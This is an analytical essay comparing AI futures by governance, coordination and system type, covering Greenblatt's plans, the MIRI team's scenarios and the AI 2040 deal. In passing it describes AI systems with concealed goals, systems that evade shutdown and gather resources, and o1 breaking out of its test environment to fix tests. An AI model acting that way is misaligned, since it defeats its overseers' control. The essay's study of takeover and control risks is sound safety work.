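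A small calculation shows what his argument depends on. Suppose that lasting peace is worth 1 to a person who controls an AGI, defeat is worth 0, and victory by force is worth v. An attack succeeds with probability s. If the person waits, someone else attacks first and wins with probability q. Attacking then looks better than waiting when

s × v > 1 − q

If an attack would succeed nine times out of ten, attacking looks better to someone who values victory as much as peace (v = 1) once q is above 10%. For someone who values victory half as much as peace, q has to be above 55%. When q is zero, attacking looks better only to someone who values victory more than peace. The comparison to a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore fits people who want to rule, while everyone else would attack out of fear of being attacked.

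Each player's fear of being attacked grows with the number of players. If each of the others independently has a 2% chance of attacking, then q, the chance that at least one of them attacks, is about 15% with nine players and about 63% with fifty. The real chances wouldn't be independent, because each player's fear gives the others more reason to be afraid.

Some commenters in effect disputed the value of s. One doubted that attackers have such a large advantage in general, and thought biotechnology came closest but was much less convinced about other fields. Another pointed out that the number of countries with nuclear weapons has grown to nine without an obvious increase in danger, because an aggressor has to fear everyone else at once. If having more players makes retaliation more certain, it lowers s while raising q. This reply works best for attacks that others can see coming or trace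 afterwards, but Herd's example is an AGI that prepares in hiding.

Another commenter's argument, which bears on q, is that everybody with a powerful AI will also have superhuman advice. If treating the situation as a fight for sole control would obviously end in disaster, and a cooperative approach is available, a well-designed AI will tell its user so. That advice would calm people who are mainly afraid, but it wouldn't stop somebody who wants to rule and has a good chance of succeeding.

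Another objection was that the second and third steps conflict. If the first attacker wins, a pivotal act is feasible, because the attack is one. If a pivotal act is too hard, a successful attacker still can't stop others from building an AGI that displaces it. The reply in the discussion was that an act can be possible but bloody and dangerous, so responsible people may put it off and the worst person involved may eventually carry it out. This answers the logical objection, but it makes the argument depend on the least responsible person with access, and therefore on how many people have access.

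After the discussion, Herd concluded that people might survive with a handful of superintelligent AIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. He hoped that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI would see the danger, stop further development everywhere and share the benefits. They would then use their obedient AIs to work out how to build an AI with good values, and launch it as a sovereign. In Dai's terms, this plan is roughly an Interim Quality-of-Life Improver followed by a Sovereign.

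### Users and controllers

The players in Herd's argument are people who can order a self-improving AGI to do anything. A company that offers its system to a billion people but blocks dangerous requests adds no new players, because its customers can't make the system build a hidden factory.

Built-in refusals won't reliably keep the number of players down once a model's weights are published. A commenter under Herd's post pointed out that users can easily modify an open model with good values so that it simply follows orders, without losing much of its ability.

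The coup argument and the proliferation argument apply to different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Danger of a coup by insiders | Danger from many players |
|---|---|---|
| One person has full control | High | Low while nobody else has a comparable system |
| Several independent bodies have full control of their own copies | Lower, because they can resist each other | Some, with few players |
| Insiders have full control and the public has a restricted version | Still high if the insiders are few | Low until others build or steal an equivalent |
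| Anyone can run and modify the system | Lower | High |

The third arrangement resembles the one Davidson and colleagues described in 2025. Their coup argument still applies to it even though it has many users, because a restricted version doesn't help the public resist someone who has the unrestricted one. In a Corrigible Contender story, users must also have systems that can compete with the best, and an attack by any one user must be unlikely to succeed.

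Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing capabilities with independent groups, which is close to the second arrangement. Each additional group that gets full control of its own copy adds a player to Herd's game. Groups can avoid this by sharing control of a single system and requiring several people's consent for dangerous uses.

This distinction also helps with the dispute over the row on reliance on human safety. Krueger found the term vague. He also couldn't fill in the row because he didn't know what assumptions the table was based on about how widely the technology would spread or what the people who had it would be like. His complaint is reasonable, because a story that depends on human judgement can depend on the judgement of one person, a committee or everybody.

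Suppose five people have access to an obedient AI, and each independently has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse it.

| Rule | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|
| Any one of the five can act alone | 41% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% |

Each row has the same number of users with the same characters, and only the rule for giving instructions changes. The figures for joint control are too optimistic if one leader chose all five users, since they would probably share the leader's aims and might be afraid to object. Requiring unanimity also lets any one of them block a use the others urgently need.

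A "High" in Dai's row can still be correct under all three rules, because the story relies on human judgement in each case. How dangerous that reliance is depends on who has access and how many of them have to agree.

### Two British scenarios with the same capability

Slow Burn and Open Frontier, two scenarios by the Government Office for Science, can be roughly compared at one level of AI capability. Both score 1, the lowest on the office's scale, though their AIs are still much better than those of 2026. Open Frontier scores higher than Slow Burn on distribution (5 to 3) and lower on security (2 to 4).

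In Slow Burn, AI agents sometimes delete emails or fall under hackers' control, but defences generally keep pace with attacks. In Open Frontier, open-weight systems are nearly as good as closed ones but harder to monitor, and users can easily remove their safeguards. Criminals and states run automated hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown. But openness also lets outsiders examine the systems more thoroughly.

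The scores are expert judgements rather than measured effects. The comparison therefore shows what the office and its advisers consider plausible, not that raising distribution by two points would lower security by two.

Open Frontier also has wider adoption and more international tension than Slow Burn. Organisations in Open Frontier often give AI considerable access and autonomy, while those in Slow Burn usually restrict it. States launch frequent cyberattacks in both scenarios, but the attacks drive escalation in Open Frontier, while strong defences prevent serious escalation in Slow Burn. Wider adoption or greater tension could lower security even if access to the AI systems were the same.

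The distribution score also combines several variables. A score of 5 means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, open systems are about as capable as closed ones, and everyone can afford the best AI. A score of 1 means that a few companies and countries dominate, closed systems are far ahead, and the public has little access to the frontier. One company that served a billion people cheaply would score near 1 on the number of developers and near 5 on public access, and a single score would hide that combination.

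The remaining scenarios show no simple link between distribution and security. Augmented Growth has the same distribution score as Slow Burn and even better security. Transformation Economy has the lowest score for distribution and a 4 for security, but malicious users still cause serious incidents. Open-weight systems in that scenario are about 18 months behind the frontier but capable enough to help criminals a great deal.

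In Take-Off, the United States controls access to the leading systems, but the scenario scores 1 for security. The main danger comes from the AIs, which have concealed goals and considerable control over critical systems. Limiting who can instruct an AI helps much less when the AI doesn't follow its instructions.

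## Sorting by how far governments and companies coordinate

Keeping access limited for years usually requires an agreement among several developers or governments. In Dai's table, only the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver assumes strong global coordination.

The other four stories do not require an agreement, but having one would still change them. The effects in the last column are inferences from Dai's descriptions.

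| Story | Assumes strong coordination | What an agreement among the major powers would change |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Yes | The story depends on it |
| Research Assistant | No | The project would have more time for safety work and less need to defend its lead |
| Pivotal Tool | No | Several projects could carry out the act together, or might not need it |
| Corrigible Contender | No | Developers could afford safety measures that weaken a system, if all their competitors had to adopt them too |
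| Sovereign Singleton | No | Governments could choose the AI's values together, and no project would have to win a race |

Dai wrote that a Corrigible Contender can't tolerate a capability trade-off for safety. The table suggests this is true only while some competitors are free to skip the same precautions.

### Shah's free variable

In Shah's version of the quality-of-life story, people leave more autonomous AI for later. If they eventually want an AI that pursues their values without supervision, they can first take time to work out what those values are and then solve the harder alignment problem such an AI poses.

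Dai asked whether this version also assumed strong global coordination. Shah replied that coordination was "more of a free variable", which depends on how competitive the helpful AI is and how easy powerful unaligned AI is to build. He suspected his version and Dai's differed mainly in presentation.

The difference matters more than that to anyone making plans, because a failed treaty would ruin Dai's version but might do little harm to Shah's. Shah's reply also involves two questions, and answering one doesn't settle the other.

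| | Dangerous AI is hard to build | Dangerous AI is easy to build |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI keeps up with unsafe AI | Little coordination needed | A lot may be needed, because one reckless builder could be enough |
| Safe AI falls behind | Some needed, so that companies don't abandon safety to compete | A lot needed |

In the top right cell, a safe AI that sells well gives most companies no reason to build an unsafe one, but it doesn't stop the few who want to build one anyway.

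### Greenblatt's plans

Three groups of researchers have named scenarios by coordination instead of by the AI in them. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, orders five plans by how much political will they need. The fifth, Plan E, is for a world in which almost nobody makes an effort.

| Plan | Who makes time for safety work | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
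| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by using up its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Very little, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

The plans don't specify a system type. The Research Assistant story could be part of any of the first four, but its chances of success would differ greatly between them. If AI makes safety research five times as fast, Plan A's ten years are enough for 50 years' worth of work at today's pace, Plan B's one to three years for 5 to 15 years' worth, and Plan C's two to nine months for between ten months' and just under four years' worth. A safety problem that needs ten years' worth of work would be solvable under Plan A, and under Plan B if there were at least two years, but not under Plan C.

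According to an AI-generated abstract of the post, Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. An example with invented probabilities shows how this can make sense. Suppose the world has a 5% chance of following Plan A and a 40% chance of following Plan D. Research that halved the risk under Plan A would lower the overall risk by less than 0.2 percentage points, while research that lowered the risk under Plan D by five points would lower it by two.

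Campaigning for more political will lowers the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points for each percentage point of probability it moves from Plan E to Plan A. Moving three points would lower the risk slightly more than the research on Plan D does in the example, so the recommendation depends on how hard it is to change governments' minds.

### The MIRI team's four scenarios

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, has a team that works on governance. In the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the four scenarios differ in how governments respond to advanced AI:

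- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work (the Off Switch). Later they use it for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI (the Halt), which lasts until researchers can justify going on. That could take decades.
- **US National Project.** The US government races to build advanced AI and takes control of AI development everywhere.
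- **Light-Touch.** Private companies carry on much as they do now, with little government intervention.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries develop AI slowly because each threatens to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead.

The team rates each scenario on four dangers. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or institutions, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
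|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings describe the dangers within each scenario, not how likely it is to be achieved. The team lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the Halt and calls it an incomplete strategy, since people would still have to decide what to build afterwards. Even the Halt has a medium risk of bad lock-in, presumably because institutions that could stop AI everywhere would be very powerful.

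In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, fear of sabotage could slow AI development without an agreement. It could restrain rivals well enough for something like the quality-of-life story, at least for a while. But AI projects must be secure enough to keep their work from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to see their progress and sabotage it. The MIRI team thinks this is possible while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that it may not last.

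Greenblatt's plans and the MIRI scenarios overlap only roughly.

| Who holds AI back | Greenblatt | MIRI team |
|---|---|---|
| The major powers, by agreement | Plan A | Off Switch and Halt |
| One government | Plan B | US National Project, if it slows down for safety |
| Rival states, by threats | None | Threat of Sabotage |
| The leading company | Plan C | Light-Touch |
| A small team inside a company | Plan D | Light-Touch |
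| Almost nobody | Plan E | Light-Touch |

The first row covers two different policies. Under Greenblatt's Plan A, countries keep developing AI slowly for ten years, while under the Halt they stop frontier work. Someone who proposes "international coordination" therefore has to say what the countries agree to do.

The second row doesn't distinguish who coordinates with whom. A national project could unite all the AI companies in one country and still make the race between countries worse. Its planners also have to choose a kind of AI. They could launch a sovereign AI or use a task AI to shut down foreign projects, which would be a pivotal act by a state.

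### AI 2040 and its alternatives

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, tells the story of one agreement in much more detail. The title reuses Greenblatt's name for the most cooperative plan. Its authors, who include Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

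*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario, explains how the deal works. Neither government trusts the other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each chip to a licensed customer.
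2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records help with the rest. The authors estimate that the search would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country install monitoring equipment. The equipment would take one or two years to develop.

In the early 2030s, existing companies in both countries then train stronger AIs under a shared limit on capability, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the most brilliant humans. People keep these AIs in guarded data centres, monitor them with other AIs, and use them to work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very sure the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make policy.

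In this story the agreement determines the other world conditions.

| World condition | Without the deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | Superintelligence in 2030 | A pause in the mid-2030s and superintelligence in 2040 |
| Polarity | A race that one side may win decisively | Several companies in at least two countries, all under the same limit |
| Access | Each company decides | Everyone can use the AIs, but they run only in monitored data centres |

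Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. Even with this slowdown, change would feel fast to people living through it, because the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Keeping the two powers level would take more than a limit on AI. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American one would gain on the other each year by a factor of

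2.5 / 2 = 1.25

and after ten years it would have gained by a factor of 1.25¹⁰, or about nine. The scenario therefore also restricts growth driven by AI to special zones that all parties monitor. An agreement about one condition may need further agreements to keep the others in place.

World conditions are therefore partly a matter of choice for the most powerful actors. The American president and the Chinese leader could together change the speed of takeoff, while a safety researcher or a small country has to take it as given. Takeoff speed also affects coordination, because a fast takeoff leaves less time to negotiate. One of the scenario's authors wrote in an online discussion that secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began only once AI was already doing most of the work of improving itself.

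The scenario combines elements of several stories in Dai's list. It begins much like the Improver, with AIs that cure diseases while researchers work on safety. The same AIs are also research assistants, and by the end they have some of the authority of a sovereign. The AI Futures Project sketches other plans, and commenters have proposed variants.

| Plan | Main lever | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
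| Plan A | Audited data centres and a shared limit that rises over time | Superintelligence in 2040 |
| A commenter's variant of Plan A | Severe limits on the chip supply, while algorithms keep improving more slowly | A delay of 15 to 30 years |
| Plan S | A shutdown of AI development | A delay that some supporters hope would exceed 25 years |
| Plan D | None, since it is a race | Superintelligence around 2031 |

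Three of the four plans need strong coordination but would produce very different worlds in 2035. Under Plan A, people would be using AIs as capable as the most brilliant humans, while Plan S would have banned building them.

### How long a deal can last

The main argument for Plan A over Plan S is that agreements break down. Alexander points out that START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before the second one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. If the chance of collapse is p in every year, the chance that a deal lasts n years is

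(1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 3% | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| 10% | 35% | 7% | 0.5% |

At 3% a year, a ten-year plan will probably last long enough, but a 25-year plan probably won't. At 10%, neither is likely to.

The table leaves out what happens after a collapse. If Plan A collapsed in 2036, both countries would already have AIs as capable as the most brilliant humans, so a new race would start much closer to superintelligence than the old one did. If Plan S collapsed, the race would resume from roughly where it had stopped, but with much less alignment research done than under Plan A. A shorter plan is more likely to finish, but it may fail at a more dangerous moment.

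One commenter suggested making a shutdown harder to reverse by destroying many of the existing chips, the chip factories and their machines. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would gain little under Plan A, because everyone else would also have strong AI, but under Plan S it could be a few years from superintelligence while the rest of the world was still negotiating how to start again.

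### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Plan A has a similar weakness, since the search would miss about 1.5% of the chips. Plan A calculates that a secret project using those chips would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. A reader found this estimate baffling, because the deal begins only about a year before superintelligence would have arrived in an open race.

A simplified calculation shows how a year of work could turn into a decade. Suppose that a project with all of a country's chips would need W years, that the secret project has a share h of them, and that research speed rises with computing power raised to the power a. The secret project then needs

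W × (1/h)ᵃ years

With W at one year and h at 1.5%, the result is 67 years if a is 1, about eight years if a is 0.5, and three and a half years if a is 0.3. The authors' estimate of more than ten years requires a to be at least 0.55. If the search found only 95% of the chips, the eight-year figure would fall to about four and a half. The deal's safety therefore depends heavily on how much research slows when chips are scarce, which nobody has measured under such conditions. Plan A also requires companies to publish their research ideas, which a secret project could use too.

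Other critics think the deal restricts the wrong thing by limiting large collections of chips, because researchers might discover a method that needs only modest hardware. Steve Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, has predicted that once people know the right method, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to build superintelligence. Alexander accepts that no deal between distrustful countries could work once scattered academic computers are enough to train a dangerous AI.

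The coup report estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, over ten years. Training that took 100,000 chips at the start would take about two at the end. If the requirement fell only by a factor of 1.5 each year, the same training would take about 1,700 chips after ten years.

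Plan A therefore tries to slow the improvement of algorithms as well. Companies have to publish their discoveries, so they can't profit from keeping them secret and have less reason to look for them. Regulators also steer companies toward larger training runs instead of cleverer methods. A commenter who supported this approach estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power. If so, limits on chips would slow that progress too.

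The critic who raised the problem wasn't convinced, because companies have often given away their best ideas. Google, for example, published the design that OpenAI and Anthropic later used to build their models. He wanted penalties for spreading new research. That would address the problem more directly, but besides data centres, governments would have to police papers and conversations, which are much harder to find.

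Another commenter described how enforcement might go wrong even with everything in the open. An Indian company publishes a paper, approved by its regulator, about making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the AI has also become more intelligent and that the paper leaves out the details they would need to check. Standard tests don't show any increase in intelligence, and American officials have to judge the complaint alongside many others, some of them unfair. Enforcing a shared limit on capability depends on tests that measure capability accurately.

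### Whether the political will exists

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought its technical assumptions were clear but its political ones weren't. The scenario seems to require political leaders to accept by 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way and that China is central to it. The reader doubted that politicians think this way, and asked why a government that feared AI companies wouldn't take them over. In the reader's view, a deal with China is incompatible with private ownership of the companies.

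Inspectors can audit a data centre whoever owns it, so that conclusion goes too far. But a government takeover would change the scenario's polarity, because several competing companies would become two national projects. The two governments would then control access to AI and the pace of its development.

Alexander acknowledges that America's wisdom in the story is an assumption, while its rivals have to behave believably. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. By the same reasoning, the United States has a motive to refuse, since it would be giving up a lead. In the scenario, it agrees because its leaders come to fear losing control of AI more than they value being ahead.

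One of the authors has said that Plan A probably won't happen, because the US government would have to decide to change course. He expects political will to grow as AI has larger effects, though perhaps too late. Alexander answers such doubts with the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready. The MIRI team likewise wants countries to build the Off Switch before they agree on whether to use it. Both positions depend on a crisis coming early enough to act on. Greenblatt's recommendation does not depend on this, because work on Plans C and D is useful even if governments never agree.

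### Agreements in late 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had announced no limits on its development. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would meet by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that the talks are only about systems far beyond human level. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for communicating about incidents, but the Chinese text calls the subject "AI" rather than "super intelligence".

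The channel cannot function yet. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow.

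Before Trump and Xi met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, in Shenzhen, he announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

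Chip policy was moving away from joint control. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Bessent also wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, which Plan A would require the United States to give up.

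The agreement among companies is more specific. In late September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement with the White House to strengthen internal oversight of their models. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by the end of December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes the White House statement.

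British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use his country's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to reach a broader international "pact" on AI safety at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, few people know what form the pact would take, and it would need American and Chinese approval. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

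| Part of Plan A | What governments and companies had announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint control of new chips | Nothing joint; the United States restricts sales to China |
| A shared record of where existing chips are | Nothing |
| Audits of each other's data centres | Nothing; American companies promise to hire an external auditor |
| A shared limit on capability | Nothing |
| Warnings about incidents | An agreement to set up a channel |

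The MIRI team's closest scenario is Light-Touch. Among Greenblatt's plans, Plan C applies if the leading company has a lead of at least two months and is willing to use it for safety, and Plan D applies otherwise. The median lead in Epoch AI's record since early 2024 is about seven weeks, slightly too short for Plan C, though a company may have a longer lead in unreleased models.

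## Deciding whether the system type stays in the name

Greenblatt's plans and the MIRI team's scenarios don't specify what kind of AI people build. A government deciding how long to slow AI development may not need to know, but an engineer at an AI company does, because "Plan C" doesn't indicate whether to work on a system that answers questions or one that acts.

### What the type tells a researcher

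A system-type name such as "Oracle" refers to a decision that developers have to make. A company can limit a model to answering questions or let the same model run programs and spend money, and it can reverse the decision later. Very few people can choose the speed of takeoff or the number of rivals.

Safety problems also differ by type. People have to get a sovereign's values right before launch, while a task AI can tempt its users for as long as they have it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern repeats several problems with oracles that Bostrom raised. An oracle's idea of what counts as staying inside its "box" may change as it learns more about the world. It may also steer users toward easy questions, or try to simplify the world to make events easier to predict. A researcher can work on these problems without knowing how many companies are competing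 or whether governments have signed a treaty.

The system type also often shows what a line of research is for, which is what Dai's list was meant to show. Hobson objected that most technical work could serve most of the stories, which would weaken this case. But research on safe oracles, cited in reply, seems to be motivated mainly by the Pivotal Tool story.

Both claims can be true, because Hobson was writing about what research could be useful for, and the reply was about why people do it. As an exception, Hobson thought work on "satisficers" (AIs that settle for a good enough result) was less relevant to sovereigns, so he too used the system type to judge where research would help.

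The oracle example also shows that the system type leaves out the size of the project's lead and how the project uses the system. The same safe oracle could help a project with a small lead do research, or help one with a huge lead carry out a pivotal act.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

The main argument against type-based names is that competition may determine the type, whatever developers would prefer. "Tool AI" would then describe a result, and the name should include the conditions that lead to it. Much of this dispute goes back to Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces his argument:

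1. A tool such as Google Maps isn't trying to maximise anything in the world, so it has no reason to trick its user.
2. Intelligence seems to consist of considering possible actions and scoring them. Both steps come before anyone carries out an action.
3. If programmers can separate these steps from the action, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to explain.
4. An AGI could therefore run as a tool. It would be extremely useful, much safer than an agent, and able to help researchers make agents safe.

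Karnofsky said he wasn't highly confident about the second step, but he thought a tool should be the "default picture" of how AGI would work. In his view, an oracle has goals of its own and is dangerous unless people keep it in a box, but a tool has no goals, so it doesn't need to be contained.

He also answered objections. Some people thought an AI had to become an agent to improve itself, but he replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others thought a tool would need to act to collect data, and he replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect.

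The third objection was that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky answered that a programmer who launched an agent for this reason would be ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe agents that slowed the project down. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, which was working on a theory of safe agents. But it means that a tool AI success story also needs someone who can stop everyone else from launching agents, through access control or coordination.

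Commenters on the post disagreed about whether anyone could do this. One compared agents to the atomic bomb, which scientists would have built even if others had urged them to work on something less destructive. Another replied that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, but conceded that such a weapon takes huge infrastructure and political will, while building an agent may take only knowledge once computers are powerful enough.

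### Gwern's case that agents will win

Gwern argues that agents will replace tools for two reasons: they are worth more to their users, and they become more intelligent.

The economic argument starts with the time a person takes to check an AI's decisions. If that person accounts for a share h of the total time, removing them makes the whole process faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − h)

In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, so faster software can at most double the system's speed. The table extends the example to a process in which the human initially takes 10% of the time and the machine then speeds up.

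| Speed of the machine's part | Human share of the total time | Speed-up from removing the human |
|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 9 times faster | 50% | 2 times |
| 90 times faster | 91% | 11 times |

Human input may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare the openings.

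Eric Drexler's model of AI services suggests a limit to this argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he distinguishes tactical actions, where speed is often critical, from strategic planning, where quality matters more. An AI that can make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest an excellent option to a person, and he expects senior decision makers to keep their authority. By the formula above, removing a one-day review from a one-year project makes it less than 0.3% faster. But if AI shortened the rest of the project to a day, the same review would take up half the total time. The pressure to remove people therefore depends on takeoff speed as well as on the kind of decision.

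On intelligence, Gwern argues that a system learns better if it can choose what to do. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a line where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs roughly 1,000 examples if they are random, but about ten if it can choose each one, because it can then halve the remaining stretch every time. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which first learned to predict human moves but went from professional to superhuman level only by playing against itself.

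A short proof then extends the point to all tools:

1. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate.
2. Where other actions don't help, it can do this and perform as well as a tool.
3. Where they do help, it can perform better.
4. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool.

Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to refrain from acting, and enough time to benefit from what it learns by exploring. The proof is also only about performance, so it doesn't count the harm the agent's actions might cause to others. An agent that could limit itself to giving advice won't necessarily do so.

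Many of Gwern's examples involve modest actions, such as choosing which part of a picture to examine. A system can learn this way and still only answer its users' questions. Drexler similarly argues that training a system by reward doesn't by itself make the finished product an agent that seeks rewards. The argument about intelligence is therefore stronger support for the claim that developers will use agent-like methods in training than for the claim that they must release agents.

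*Tools want to become agents* describes another route. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of the person's resources. These include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. A user who follows that plan turns the tool into an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* accepts the danger but denies that it is specific to tools, because anyone who can build an aligned AGI of any type can probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent.

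Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare but very bad outcomes may "slow or stop the adoption" of agents, though the pressure to adopt them will remain. Competition therefore determines the system type only under certain conditions, and a scenario's name can include those conditions.

### What the agents of 2026 show

AI companies have moved in the direction Gwern predicted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that the leading companies are increasingly focused on agents that can plan and act across almost all human tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who co-wrote it, told Fortune (2026) that agents' abilities had since progressed "in an exponential way". He called the pressure to automate work and reduce costs "irresistible". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site that accompanies a book on AI risk, says companies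 are making AI more agentic because customers want it. It also gives examples of systems taking the initiative, such as OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests.

This is strong evidence against Karnofsky's default picture. It is much weaker evidence that tools can't succeed, because it comes from a single setting, in which several companies are closely matched and no international agreement restricts agents. Companies might build different systems if a treaty limited autonomy, or if one careful company were years ahead.

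The spread of agents also doesn't show which of Gwern's arguments is right. Customers may pay for an agent because it saves them work, even if it is no more intelligent than a tool. One reply to Gwern is that most of the intelligence comes from very large models that learn to predict fixed data, and that agents use this intelligence. On that view, tools and agents are more parts of the same system than rivals.

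It also doesn't favour the Sovereign Singleton over the Pivotal Tool. An agent that writes a program and then waits for the next request is a task AI. "Agent" covers everything from such a system to one that runs the world, so naming a scenario "Agent AI" would lose even the distinctions that Bostrom's types make.

### Proposals that still lead with the type

Three well-known proposals put the system type first. They depend to different degrees on world conditions, many of which are openly stated.

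**Comprehensive AI Services.** Drexler's collection of AI services would include a service that develops new ones. A translation service could know more about psychology, history and engineering than any human and still only translate. People could also request an agent, but AI progress as a whole wouldn't depend on agents.

Drexler expects broad services to arrive before independent agents of similar ability, and his proposal depends on this order. People would then have time to strengthen their defences before a hostile agent appeared. He considers the proposal compatible with both centralised and decentralised development. He warns that the services could help malicious people or make a dangerous agent easier to build. He later wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated".

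Dai couldn't fill in a column for this proposal, and he wasn't sure that any safety researchers were aiming for it. One reason may be that Drexler leaves open how centralised the services would be. A single company that provides all the services may have a great advantage over everyone else, but nobody needs an advantage if thousands of companies provide them. The system type doesn't determine which case applies, so the row on required capability advantage has no single correct entry until somebody chooses one.

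**Scientist AI.** Bengio and his co-authors propose a system that explains the world from observations, without acting in it or trying to imitate or please people. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with a part that answers questions. Bengio writes in *Introducing LawZero* that the system would have no memory between questions and would estimate the probability of a statement given other statements. It would treat what people write as evidence to explain, which may be false. This is meant to avoid a problem Gwern noticed in GPT-3, an early language model that learned only to predict text but became good at imitating agents.

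A Scientist AI has at least three possible uses. It could speed up research, including safety research. It could act as a guardrail by estimating whether an agent's next action would cause harm. Bengio's *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* also presents non-agentic AI as a possible first step toward safe agents. The same system could therefore appear in a Research Assistant story, in a world full of competing agents, or on the way to a sovereign.

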